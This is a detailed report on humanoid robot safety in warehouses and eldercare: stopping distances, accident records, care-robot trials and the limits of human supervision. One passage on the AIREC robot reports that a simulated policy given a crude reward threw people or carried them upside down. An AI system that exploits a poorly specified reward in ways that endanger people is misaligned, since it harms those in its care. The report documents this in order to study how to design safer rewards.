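An independent safety controller can override the rest of the robot's software. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the controller runs on the robot and doesn't need a cloud connection, while the fleet software that assigns jobs runs separately. The robot therefore keeps this protection if it loses its connection, which it didn't with Agility's earlier external controller.

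The principle behind keeping a safe distance is called speed and separation monitoring. The robot measures how far away people are and compares this with the distance it needs to stop in time. If the gap gets too small, it slows down or stops. Unlike a light curtain, which triggers at a fixed line, this method lets the required distance change with the robot's speed. In a simplified form, the distance is

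S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + B + M

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The robot takes time t_r to react and t_s to stop, and travels a distance B while braking. M is a margin for measurement errors and the reach of a person's arm.

Suppose a robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and one second to brake from 0.5 m/s, which is close to the slowest stop in the Siemens test cell. If it brakes equally hard at other speeds and a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the distances are as follows.

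| Robot's speed | Time to halt | Person walks | Robot travels | Distance needed, before margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.96 m | 0.09 m | 1.0 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.0 s | 1.76 m | 0.30 m | 2.1 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 2.0 s | 3.36 m | 1.10 m | 4.5 m |

Slowing down helps mainly because the robot stops sooner, which gives the person less time to approach. A walking robot benefits less than the table suggests, because even at low speed it may have to finish a step before it can stop.

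Wheeled warehouse robots already rely on keeping a safe distance. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told a trade-show audience in 2025 that this method is harder to apply to humanoids because they have to actively keep their balance and their job is to touch things (Tech Briefs, 2025). A wheeled robot can treat everything in its path as an obstacle, but Agility's Digit has to tell people from objects. It has to walk up to a conveyor and reach over it while keeping its distance from a worker on the other side.

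Agility proposes to measure how well its models perform, identify the causes of their failures, and keep checking them after delivery in case performance drifts. These checks would provide the right kind of evidence for a learned detector, but *Built for the Real World* gives no detection rate for Digit 5 and no performance level for its safety functions.

Even a perfect detector can't see around corners. If a worker steps out from behind a rack 1.5 m ahead, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s will stop too late, because it needs 2.1 m between them. It could slow to 0.25 m/s near every corner, or receive a warning from a sensor mounted on the rack. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the safety company FORT Robotics is working with Agility on such "outside-in" sensing. Outside sensors need a dependable link with little delay, because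 a walking person covers another 16 cm in each extra 0.1 seconds.

FORT Robotics supplies a wearable pendant that a manager can use to stop a robot. According to the company's *FORT Wireless E-Stop Pro* page, the pendant's stop commands are certified to SIL 3. The certificate covers only the command, so the robot's response to it needs separate evidence.

Frequent stops could make it uneconomic to run robots without barriers. If people pass a robot 30 times an hour and it stops for 20 seconds each time, it loses ten minutes of every hour. Managers would then have a reason to shorten the safety distances or to keep people out of the robot's area, as a barrier would.

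### Dates and certification

Digit 5 is coming later than Agility first suggested. In late 2024, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, expected a cooperatively safe Digit within 18 months, or by mid-2026, according to New Market Pitch. IIoT World reported that Schaeffler expected to run one without a cage by the end of 2026. Agility now plans to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027 and to make Digit 5 generally available at the end of that year.

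In its stock-market filing, the company nevertheless projects around 800 Digit 5 units in 2027, Crowe reports. Most would have to reach customers before or just as the robot became generally available. GXO plans to start using the older Digit 4, which needs barriers, at two more warehouses in early 2027 and to switch to Digit 5 later.

Accounts of Agility's progress on cooperative safety conflict. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an Agility executive calls it a hard problem and adds, "we have solved it". In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news still described it as a development goal. The later account is more plausible, since the robot has not yet reached customers.

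Agility has joined NVIDIA's inspection laboratory, which helps companies prepare for certification by independent bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, according to Fox News' *'CyberGuy': New robots make AI something anyone can try at home*. Joining the laboratory does not certify a robot. A buyer would still need a certificate from one of those bodies for the complete robot, covering how it detects people and then stops.

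### How conventional robots hurt workers

Accident records for ordinary industrial robots cover far more working hours than any humanoid has worked. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths. Robots fixed in place were involved in 83% of them, and in 78% a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

Non-fatal injuries follow a similar pattern. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, searched OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 accidents with robots. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots, and the main injuries included finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mostly broke people's legs and feet. Neither study can give an accident rate, because nobody recorded how many hours people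 spent near the robots. OSHA's reports also leave out minor injuries and injuries in many states that run their own safety programmes.

Two deaths show how a work cell can fail to protect people. In 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker at a car-parts factory in Alabama, entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. OSHA found that the robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. In 2015, a robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a factory in Michigan. Her husband alleged in a lawsuit that the robot had entered her section from a neighbouring one that it should not have left.

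Much of this applies to humanoids in work cells. Staff have to go in to pick up dropped totes, free jammed grippers and inspect fallen robots, and if a robot fails ten times a shift, they have to go in often. The usual precaution is to shut off the machine's power and lock the switch before starting work. With a walking robot, staff first have to seat it or hang it from a frame. They also have to lock out any other robot that could walk into the same area.

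The records are less useful for predicting what will happen once the barriers are gone. A stationary robot can reach only people who enter its cell, but a mobile humanoid can approach people who don't know it is there, and it can also fall. Injuries caused by wheeled robots may be a better guide to collisions, but most of these robots are low and hit feet and legs, while a humanoid's arms and head are at the height of a person's chest and face.

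### What has gone wrong with humanoids

Most mishaps with humanoids leave no official record. US employers must report deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and eye losses to OSHA, but they don't have to report a robot that falls over beside someone without touching them. Evidence of these unrecorded mishaps comes from witness accounts, news reports and video clips.

In one near miss, Rodney Brooks, a founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, was close to a Digit when it fell. Ars Technica's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* describes his reluctance to go near walking robots since then as a lasting effect of the encounter. His limit of ten feet (about 3 m) is a personal rule of thumb, but it is close to the distances that the stopping calculation gives. Brooks also co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest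 in how walking robots compare with wheeled ones.

Several incidents in 2025 took place in public, and they differ in how much is known about them.

| Date | What happened | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A Unitree H1 lurched towards spectators at a festival in China | Video shows staff pulling it back; organisers called it a robot failure, but no detailed investigation is public |
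| April 2025 | Robots fell during a half-marathon in Beijing | Reporters saw one crash into a railing and bring down its human operator |
| May 2025 | A humanoid hanging from a small crane thrashed its limbs near two people | The clip went viral; its cause is unconfirmed |
| November 2025 | The Russian robot AIdol fell on its face at its public debut in Moscow | Journalists were present, and the maker acknowledged the fall |
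| December 2025 | A Tesla Optimus knocked over water bottles and fell backwards at an event in Miami | The fall is on video; the popular explanation, that a remote operator had taken off a headset, is unconfirmed |

The Beijing race is the best documented of these cases. It is also the most relevant to warehouses because the person who fell was the robot's operator, who had to work close to it, as a technician does in a work cell.

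The May clip looks the most alarming, but a balance-control failure is a more likely explanation than the attack that many people described when they shared it. A balance controller is designed to work with the feet pushing against the ground. If the robot hangs in the air, its movements don't have the predicted effect, and the controller may make larger and larger corrections. The owner of another H1, which thrashed in a similar way that summer, said he had run its walking software while its feet were off the floor. A flailing metal limb can break bones whatever the cause, but the remedy is a rule about when to switch on the controller and where to stand.

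Staged videos of a robot behaving well call for the same caution. In Agility's film, Digit 5 drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner, which Tangermann describes as cowering. The film shows that the robot can respond this way, but not how often it would miss a person.

None of the incidents in the table is known to have caused a serious injury. This is weak evidence of safety, because most humanoids still work at a distance from people, and widely shared clips are a poor sample of what happens in factories. The clips do confirm that walking robots fall in ordinary use and in front of crowds, including at events that matter most to their makers.

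### Legs or wheels

Wheels would remove much of the danger of falling. Claims Journal notes that a legged robot such as Digit is less predictable and riskier near people than a similar one on wheels. Supporters of legged robots reply that legs let a robot go where people go. Sacra's investor research, *Humanoids Enable Brownfield Retrofits*, gives narrow aisles, stairs, ramps and the metal plates between a loading dock and a lorry as examples.

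These advantages matter in an old warehouse with several levels, where installing fixed conveyors could require years of rebuilding. A legged robot can also lean its whole body to balance a load, so it can lift from the floor without a wide base. Digit 5's new legs are meant to help it pick up heavy objects from low positions.

The work that humanoids do today makes little use of the advantages of legs. Digit carries totes and baskets across a few metres of flat floor. At BMW, the Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and put them on a fixture, where a conventional robot arm welded them. As long as a legged robot has to stay in a work cell, it can't use the stairs, and the customer still has to alter the building by putting up barriers.

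Wheeled robots can already do some of the same jobs at a similar pace. The HMND 01 Alpha that moved 60 totes an hour for Siemens was the wheeled model, according to The Next Web (2026). Digit moved 66 an hour at a trade show. The two tests differed too much to show which robot is better, but neither suggests that moving totes requires legs.

A robot does not necessarily need legs to carry a heavy load. Suppose a 100 kg robot has a wheeled base that extends 30 cm in front of its centre of mass, and holds Digit 5's maximum load of 22.7 kg 70 cm in front of that centre. Ignoring the weight of its arms, the load's tipping effect is only about a third of what the robot's weight can resist. Hard braking and sloping floors would reduce that margin, so a wheeled robot still needs a speed limit. It can still tip over, and it can also run over someone's foot.

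Fixed machines may be an even better choice. Warehouse Automation's *Humanoid Robots in Warehouses* argues that warehouses pay for throughput, and raises the question of how a humanoid half as productive as a human picker would compare with conveyors, sorters or wheeled robots. A conveyor that moves the same totes all day doesn't need to balance or use AI to recognise people. But it is a poor choice where the layout changes often or the volume is too low to justify installing it.

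For moving totes on a flat floor, wheeled robots or fixed equipment have a stronger safety case than legged robots, and their published performance is at least as good. Legs make sense where a robot must regularly cross steps or gaps that the owner can't remove and that a wheeled machine couldn't cross with a lift or ramp. Few published deployments are in such places.

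## What changes when the person nearby is old, frail or confused?

Even a robot on wheels can seriously injure a care home resident if it drops them or stops halfway while carrying them. Warehouse robots are safest when they keep away from people, but the care work that strains staff most is holding residents.

### Care tasks ranked by risk

A robot that is safe enough for one care task may be dangerous for another. The table ranks four groups of tasks from lowest to highest risk, assuming no carer is beside the robot.

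| Task | Worst credible failure | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and reminders | The resident trusts wrong advice or misses a vital medicine | Perhaps nobody until a carer checks |
| Fetching and cleaning | The robot falls on the resident, or leaves something they trip over | The resident, who may be unable to call for help |
| Feeding and medicines | The resident chokes or takes the wrong drug | A carer in the room; otherwise perhaps nobody for hours |
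| Lifting, dressing and bathing | The robot drops, crushes or scalds the resident | The resident at once, but only a carer within reach could help |

The risk in the first row is for a device that sits on a table. If a walking humanoid talks with the person instead, the risk is at least as high as in the second row, because the robot can fall.

Many injuries get worse when treatment is late, and some are hard to notice. A fall is usually loud, but a wrong tablet may only make a resident drowsy, and some people with swallowing problems inhale food without coughing.

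Records of accidents with human carers broadly support the ranking. *Reported Incidents Involving Non-medical Care Workers and Nursery Teachers in Hospitals* analysed 95 incidents that affected patients in Japan. About half (48) happened while staff were repositioning or transferring someone, 17 during toileting, 13 during washing and eight during meals. Falls accounted for 44 of the incidents. These are counts rather than rates, so transfers may come first partly because staff do so many of them.

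### Why warehouse protection carries over poorly

A robot that lifts a resident out of bed has to put its arms under them, so it can't keep a safe distance. It also can't stay within the contact limits for robot arms. Those limits allow 210 N for lasting contact with the back, and half the weight of a 50 kg person is about 245 N.

The limits also come largely from tests on healthy adults. Osteoporosis makes bones brittle, so a grip that would only bruise a warehouse worker could break an old person's rib. In the Japanese incidents, 25 of the 95 patients had osteoporosis and 29 had cognitive impairment. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to tell anyone that a grip hurts.

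Warehouse workers learn where the robot operates and how to stop it, but a resident with dementia may forget a warning within minutes, walk past a sign or mistake a humanoid for a visitor. The resident may also grab the robot for balance. If a 66 kg robot stands with its centre of mass 10 cm behind its toes, a steady forward pull of about 54 N at a height of 1.2 m, roughly the weight of a 5.5 kg shopping bag, is enough to start tipping it over. The robot can resist by leaning back or taking a step, but either response moves the support the resident is holding.

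During a transfer, a protective stop can cause an accident. If a robot freezes while a resident is half off the bed, the resident may slide out of its arms, and one carer may not be strong enough to free them. If the robot cuts its power, its arms may sag. A lifting robot is therefore in its minimum risk condition when the person is lying or sitting on something solid. After a fault, the robot must still have enough strength and control to lower them there. Many powered hoists have an emergency lowering control for this purpose.

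### Robots that lift people

Between 2006 and 2015, the Japanese humanoids RI-MAN, RIBA and TWENDY-ONE made the first transfers of people from bed to chair, according to *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026). A caregiver still had to do key parts of the job, such as lifting the person's legs, and had to adjust the robot's movements to the person's height. Strength was not the main obstacle, and although *CART-MPC* (2025) gives payloads of up to 80 kg for a group of robots that includes RIBA and its successor ROBEAR, it still finds a large gap between what people need and what robots can do.

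The newest Japanese attempt is AIREC, a humanoid on a mobile base. Miller and colleagues, from the University of Edinburgh, Waseda University and other institutions, trained it in simulation by trial and error. When the basic reward was for bringing the person closer to the wheelchair, the simulated robot sometimes threw the person through the air or carried them upside down by the ankles. The team then added rewards for keeping its arms close to the person and for following a rough path to the chair. With these, the simulated robot learned to carry the person steadily in under an hour of training.

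The team tested the real robot with a 15 kg medical mannequin whose wrists and knees were loosely tied. In two different layouts, AIREC lifted the mannequin from a bed, carried it to a wheelchair and put it down without human help. It replayed movements recorded in simulation, at a third of the original speed, and did not react to the mannequin. The same movements sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. AIREC's safety stops also frequently halted it while it was lowering the mannequin, which would have left a real person hanging above the wheelchair. The stops happened because several joints were close to their limits, and the team found no way to prevent them.

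AIREC can carry at most about 35 kg. Miller and colleagues calculate that each shoulder would need about 375 newton-metres of torque to hold a 50 kg person half a metre away, but the present motors provide 220. They appear to have assumed that each shoulder bears the person's whole weight. If two arms shared it equally, each would need about 245 newton-metres, still more than the motors provide.

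The person's movement is a harder problem than motor strength, because stronger motors already exist. In simulation, the team pushed the person's chest at random with forces of 300 to 500 N to imitate spasms, and the robot learned to hold on more tightly. A tighter grip keeps a struggling person from falling but might also injure them. The team considers whole-body touch sensing essential for future versions of the robot.

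A lifting robot would need an extremely low failure rate. A home where 50 residents each need four transfers a day has 73,000 transfers a year. A robot that dropped someone once in every 10,000 transfers would do so about seven times a year.

At a competition in a Beijing retirement community in August 2026, a stronger Chinese prototype with two arms lifted a man from a mock care bed and set him down in a chair, according to Beijing Daily's *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026). Its maker says it can lift up to 90 kg and had previously tested it only in the laboratory. The demonstration shows that such a robot can lift an adult who keeps still, but many residents will move while being lifted.

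*Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024) takes a more promising approach. The humanoid pushes and operates the Hug, a commercial transfer device that Japanese carers already use, instead of carrying the person itself. The device bears the weight, so the robot can be small and light, and a weak grip or motor doesn't cause it to drop anyone. The robot could still fall on the person or push the device at the wrong moment. The project is aimed particularly at late-night shifts, when few carers are available and there may be nobody to help if something goes wrong.

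### Hoists and the injuries they cause

Any lifting robot has to be compared with the patient hoist, which lifts a person in a fabric sling hung from a boom or a ceiling track. Health Canada's *Patient lifts and risk of fall* describes the risk of injury as very low, but hoists injure and sometimes kill people.

In October 2015, NHS England warned care providers about falls from hoists, citing reports to the British medicines and devices regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists problems with hoists that don't run on mains power. BEUDAMED's *PSUR Report* (2026) counts the deaths in the same data over two years.

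| Record | Period | Reports | Harm recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| British regulator, via NHS England | 2011–2014 | 78 | 3 deaths, 9 severe injuries |
| FDA | 2021–2026 | 3,131 | 480 falls, 180 fractures, 153 head injuries |
| BEUDAMED | July 2024–June 2026 | 841 | 38 deaths, 221 injuries |

None of these figures is an accident rate, because nobody counts the lifts that go well. A report of a death does not establish that the hoist caused it, and about two thirds of the FDA reports mention no harm to the patient. Reporting also varies. American reports jumped from 438 in 2025 to 1,459 in 2026, which is hard to explain by a rise in accidents alone.

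Most of the causes listed in the British alert are human errors: too few carers for the lift, a poor assessment of what the person could do, the wrong sling, or badly fitted straps. In one case, staff hoisted a patient on their own, and the patient fell from the sling, broke both ankles and died. Equipment also fails. OR Manager's *FDA designates Class I recall for mobile lift component* (2025) describes a connector that could seem latched when it was not. The manufacturer linked the fault to one death and three serious injuries.

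A robot could prevent some of these accidents by checking every strap every time. It would be less helpful in judging whether a hoist suits a particular person on a particular day. FDA's *Patient Lifts* tells users to make sure the patient is not restless or agitated, and Health Canada lists movement during the transfer as a risk factor. A carer can see that someone is frightened, talk to them and try again later, but a robot would first have to recognise the fear.

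### What lifting does to staff

The best safety argument for lifting machines is that carers are often injured. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Number, median days away from work, and percentage of total injuries* (2020) lists 15,360 musculoskeletal injuries, mostly strains and sprains, among American nursing assistants in 2018. These made up 52% of their injuries, compared with 38% for labourers and freight movers. *Barriers and Facilitators for the Use of Patient Lifts by Healthcare Workers* gives a rate of more than 150 a year per 10,000 nursing assistants, at least five times the average for all occupations.

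Warehouse work is also dangerous. It caused 4.4 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2025, about twice the rate in American private industry as a whole, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). A robot can handle crates in a worker's place without endangering anyone else, but when it handles a resident in a carer's place, some of the carer's risk moves to the resident.

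Mechanical lifts already prevent some staff injuries. *Interventions to reduce work-related musculoskeletal disorders among healthcare staff in nursing homes* includes a study of 11,603 American staff whose employers bought lifts and trained people to use them. Compensation claims fell by 11% in the first year and 14% in the second.

The main drawback of care robots is the time they take. In *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain* (Jung, Jeong and Kwon, 2024), 22 Korean caregivers did four tasks on human models, with and without machines. The "transfer robot" was an electric hoist.

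| Task | Time by hand | Time with machine | Back-muscle effort, by hand → with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 4.5 min | 14.7 min | 44% → 12% |
| Toileting | 4.2 min | 10.0 min | 42% → 21% |
| Feeding | 4.0 min | 7.7 min | 27% → 16% |
| Repositioning in bed | 3.0 min | 3.0 min | 34% → 27% |

Effort is measured as a share of the muscle's maximum. The caregivers also reported less pain during transfers, toileting and feeding. But if ten residents each need four transfers a day, ten extra minutes per transfer adds almost seven hours of work. The caregivers got faster with practice, so the actual increase is probably smaller, but the extra time helps explain why staff in a hurry lift by hand. A humanoid that fetched the hoist and prepared the sling could save much of that time without bearing anyone's weight.

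### What robots have done in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has the most experience with robots in care homes, though few of the robots look like people. APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* divides them into three main groups, including transfer aids. *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots* reports observations from two facilities where staff had routinely worn powered lifting suits for more than two years, especially for transfers and toileting. The suit supports the carer's back, but the carer still holds the resident.

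*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, compares Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots with those that did not, over time. Robot adoption was associated with higher employment, better staff retention, less use of restraints and fewer pressure ulcers (sores caused by lying in one position too long). ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) quantifies some of these differences, with 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer falls at night.

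Well-run homes may be more likely to buy robots, which would produce the same pattern even if the robots did nothing. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) addressed this by using regional differences in subsidies. If homes in one area buy more robots only because the subsidy is larger, any difference in their results is more likely to come from the robots. They still found that robots made it easier to keep staff and that employment on flexible contracts rose.

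The benefits depend on the device. In a brief on their study, Lee and colleagues report that mobility robots, which help residents with daily physical activities, were associated with more falls. They suggest that vulnerable residents may have trouble when they use new technology to move about more. The employment effects were strongest for monitoring robots, which don't hold or move anyone. These results are a poor guide to what a humanoid with arms would do.

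*Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (2024) reviews James Wright's ethnography of robots in one Japanese care home, which is less favourable than the surveys. Wright found that each robot added to the work of front-line staff, who had to move it, set it up and look after it. The surveys and the ethnography may both be right, since a bed sensor needs far less attention than a machine that staff have to wheel to the bedside.

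### Companion robots and the humanoid pilots of 2026

Most humanoids in eldercare today entertain people rather than handle them. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, August 2026) describes a Shenzhen nursing home where one robot led residents through tai chi, another played Chinese chess and a third recited poetry. A newly delivered robot unfolded itself from its box and walked towards a resident in her seventies. The article, from the state-run Global Times, reports on a visit rather than a trial with measured outcomes.

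A tabletop device would be much safer than a walking robot for chess or poetry. Tai chi is one of the few companion activities where a body is useful, and staff could keep the robot several metres from the group.

Other pilots put robots closer to daily life. The Charm Care pilot in Japan uses a humanoid called "cinnamon" to assist staff, according to APOC Wire. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reports that a company in Wuhan planned to lend 100 humanoids to ordinary households, not specifically those of older people, from the third quarter of 2026. In the United States, ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a single household and calls lifelike, helpful home robots still mostly a pipe dream. These projects can show whether people tolerate a robot and find it useful, but they are too small to show how often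 one would hurt someone.

### Too much trust and too little

Prather and Keller warn that a robot's lifelike form leads people to overestimate its intelligence and emotional understanding. A resident might lean on a humanoid as they would on a nurse, or trust what it says about their medication. The warning is plausible, but it is based on expert judgement, not measurement, and the risk probably varies greatly between residents.

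People can also trust a robot too little. Menon's *Considering human/machine interactions* discusses the Care-O-bot, a mobile assistant that reminds people to take medicine or turn off the oven. The robot doesn't do these things itself, so it prevents harm only if the person acts. Someone who finds its interruptions annoying may ignore it or switch it off. False alarms have a similar effect on staff. One care service quoted in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), among the first in its region to use autonomous systems, said it had too many false alarms.

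Menon proposes that when a person is losing patience, a robot should drop or delay less important messages, such as offers of a drink, so that the person still listens to a warning about the oven. This is sensible for someone who occasionally forgets the oven, but not enough for someone who no longer understands the warning. An automatic cut-off on the cooker would protect both people.

The two problems call for conflicting designs. Menon cites research in which people were more willing to switch off a robot they saw as a mere device than one they saw as intelligent and social. A more personable robot could therefore get more people to take their medicine, but also lead more of them to overestimate what it can do. A plain-looking robot that is polite and rarely wrong seems the better compromise.

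Emotional dependence is harder to assess. A lonely resident might come to prefer a robot that is always patient, and suffer when a pilot programme ends or the manufacturer closes down. Some evidence suggests that attachment fades by itself. The 2025 ethics review repeats a 2007 news report in which the director of a Japanese care home said residents liked a robot called ifbot for about a month and then lost interest. This is little reassurance today, because ifbot was far less capable than a robot with a modern language model.

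Supporters reply that talking to a robot is better than being lonely, as Emmer De Albuquerque Green notes in *How concerned should we be about 'carebots'?*. That is a good reply when the person would otherwise have no one to talk to, but a weak one when a care home uses the robot to justify fewer staff visits.

### Consent when memory fails

A resident who accepts a robot's help in the morning may not recognise the robot at night, so staff can't rely on one agreement. The resident may refuse by stiffening, shouting or pushing the robot away. Stiffening or pushing during a lift can cause a fall, so a robot that fails to detect a refusal endangers the resident as well as overriding their wishes.

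Relatives or a legal representative can agree in general to the use of a robot, but they aren't in the room when the resident becomes frightened. In practice, tasks that involve touch need a carer present who knows the resident and can stop the task at a safe point. This removes much of the labour saving, at least until robots can reliably recognise distress.

A resident may not understand that a robot has cameras, or that a remote operator may be looking through them. Emmer De Albuquerque Green cites a Japanese study in which people were reluctant to share personal information with technology companies. A resident who felt the same way ten years ago may no longer be able to object to being recorded.

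Dementia also makes lifting robots hard to test. Many of the people who most need lifting can't weigh the risks of a trial, so researchers are right to be cautious about recruiting them. The AIREC team used a mannequin for its transfers, and Jung and colleagues used human models because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Tests with mannequins leave out the behaviour that makes real transfers dangerous, such as grabbing, panicking or changing one's mind.

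### Dignity, human contact and the shortage of carers

Some of the staff Wright observed felt that the Hug, the same transfer device that RHP Friends pushes, devalued their own work and disrespected older residents. When staff transfer a resident by hand, they joke, gossip and offer reassurance, and the machine gave them less opportunity to do so. For a resident who spends most of the day alone, those few minutes may be a large part of their human contact.

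Other people value independence more than contact. Miller and colleagues quote Henry Evans, an American who has been mute and quadriplegic since a stroke in 2002, who calls robots "the best hope for significant independence" for severely disabled people. They add that someone who needs a carer to move can move only when one is free. Some people may also prefer a machine to a stranger for washing and dressing. At the Beijing competition, a 90-year-old resident tried on powered leg supports and hoped they would let him give up his walking stick.

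Older people's views of robots in care homes are mixed at best. German research in the 2025 ethics review found that older people were very critical of care robots and would see them as a sign that a home had too few nurses. By contrast, *Perceptions of Humanoid Robots in Caregiving* (Imtiaz and Khan, 2024) found that the 269 nursing-home executives it surveyed were eager to explore robots, though executives neither receive nor provide the care.

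The shortage of carers is the strongest argument for using humanoid robots in eldercare. Germany may lack up to 700,000 nursing staff by 2049, according to *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026). If nobody is available to help a resident out of bed, the robot's risks have to be weighed against the harm of lying there all day, including pressure ulcers.

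That argument applies only to robots that save time. Monitoring devices seem to, and Lee and colleagues found that carers in homes with robots spent more of their effort on tasks that need a human touch. A robot that carries laundry or meals could also save time without holding anyone. The care workers and residents who work with Emmer De Albuquerque Green instead fear lost jobs, heavier workloads and unpaid hours of training. The Japanese employment figures are some evidence against job losses, but they come from homes that received robots in addition to their staff. A home that bought humanoids to employ fewer people could get very different results, and its residents would have fewer carers to notice when a robot made a mistake.

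## What can a human supervisor prevent?

A carer who notices a robot's mistake can prevent an injury only if there is still time to act. If the robot puts the wrong tablets on a bedside table, the carer may have an hour to remove them, but if it loses its balance, the carer has about a second to respond. Human supervision therefore works best against mistakes that take time to cause harm, and only while somebody is paying attention.

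### Who supervises today's robots

Makers and their customers supervise humanoid robots in five ways, sometimes using several at once. The simplest is to give a worker on site a stop button. Staff at Agility's customer sites can stop Digit this way from outside its work cell.

In full teleoperation, an operator controls every movement. 1X uses this for its home robot, NEO, though accounts differ on how often. 1X's product page, *NEO*, describes the robot as autonomous by default, but owners can book a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide it remotely through chores it doesn't know. *NEO Home Robot Order Today* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) says NEO can open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that any task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for it alone. OODA Loop's *1x neo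 household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that 1X has not specified which functions will need human help at launch. Until 1X does, buyers should assume that a person controls NEO during any long chore. 1X says owners can also pilot NEO from anywhere, using a phone and a headset, so an untrained person could be in control.

The third arrangement is a remote operator who helps when the robot signals for help. Self-driving taxis are the best-documented example. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) describes about 70 agents on duty at any time. They advise about 3,000 cars but do not drive them, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The nearest thing to driving is a command that some American staff can use to move a stopped car forward at 2 mph. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote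 assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, nobody has used it outside training.

One person can watch a whole fleet of robots. Agility Robotics offers remote monitoring and support for its humanoid robot, Digit, through its fleet software, and companies that run delivery robots on pavements also monitor them from control rooms.

Finally, engineers can review recordings after an accident, which can prevent the same accident on every other robot that runs the same software.

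### How much time each hazard leaves

The simple model of a weight on a massless leg also shows how fast a walking robot falls. Suppose that the leg has length L and the balance controller fails while the robot is leaning at a small angle θ₀. If the foot stays where it is, the lean after t seconds is roughly

θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t × √(g/L))

For a leg 0.9 m long, √(g/L) is 3.3 per second, and the robot tips from 2° to 45° in about 1.16 seconds. Most of the visible movement comes at the end. The last column of the table gives the place where the robot would have to put its other foot to stop the fall, calculated with the capture-point formula.

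| Lean | Time since 2° | Foot must land this far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.47 s | 0.15 m |
| 10° | 0.69 s | 0.31 m |
| 20° | 0.91 s | 0.62 m |
| 30° | 1.03 s | 0.91 m |
| 45° | 1.16 s | out of reach |

A 0.6 m step is long for a robot of this size, so after 0.9 seconds the robot has almost no chance to recover.

*ExtremControl* (2026) puts human reaction time at about 0.2 seconds, but that applies to someone waiting for a signal. A surprised supervisor, who has to recognise the problem and find the button, may easily need a full second. A remote supervisor also loses time while the picture arrives and while the command travels back. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 0.15 seconds to its American centres and 0.25 seconds to those abroad. With those delays, an alert operator's command would reach the robot after 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, and a surprised operator's after 1.3 to 1.5 seconds,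 when a falling robot is well past 45°.

To prevent a fall, even an alert operator would have to react to a lean of 2°, which looks like normal walking. A stop command would not help even if it were sent in time, because a walking robot has to keep its balance to stop, so only the balance controller can prevent the fall.

Other hazards leave more time. The table uses example distances and speeds.

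| Hazard | Time before harm | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Arm hits someone 0.5 m away | 0.5 s at 1 m/s; 0.06 s at 8 m/s, the top hand speed 1X lists for NEO | Limits on speed and force |
| Finger caught in a joint | a fraction of a second | Covers and safe gaps |
| Robot falls | about 1 s | Balance controller |
| Robot walks at 0.5 m/s towards someone 3 m away | 6 s, minus up to 1.1 s to halt | Robot's sensors, or an alert person |
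| Robot carries cleaner instead of milk from a kitchen 20 m away | 40 s | A person who checks its hands |
| Robot leaves the wrong tablets by a bed | minutes to hours | A carer who checks the tablets |

A simple safety layer can't detect the last two mistakes, so people and protective devices complement each other. Devices react quickly to distance, speed and force, while people are slower but understand what a task means.

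Designers can also give people more time by slowing the robot down. An arm that moves at 0.25 m/s takes two seconds to cover half a metre, long enough for someone standing beside it to step back.

### Controlling a robot from far away

Delay also makes the operator's movements less accurate. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a study of robot training data, explains that delay builds up in the network, in the software that smooths the operator's movements, in the robot's joints and in the returning video. Because the operator sees the robot's earlier position, they overshoot, wait and then move back. The effect is strongest in fine work.

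*ExtremControl* estimates the delays in ten earlier humanoid systems by comparing the movements of operator and robot in published videos. The delays ranged from 178 milliseconds to more than 700. The paper's own system cut the delay to 54 milliseconds with wired motion tracking and 64 with a wireless headset. With a delay this short, an operator could use the robot to return ping-pong balls, which the paper says earlier systems can't do. *Teleopit* (2026) reports delays of 50 to 150 milliseconds over Wi-Fi for another humanoid system.

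In these systems, the operator was close to the robot. If an operator in another city used the 64-millisecond system over a link as fast as Waymo's American one, the full loop would take about 0.36 seconds. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 18 cm in that time.

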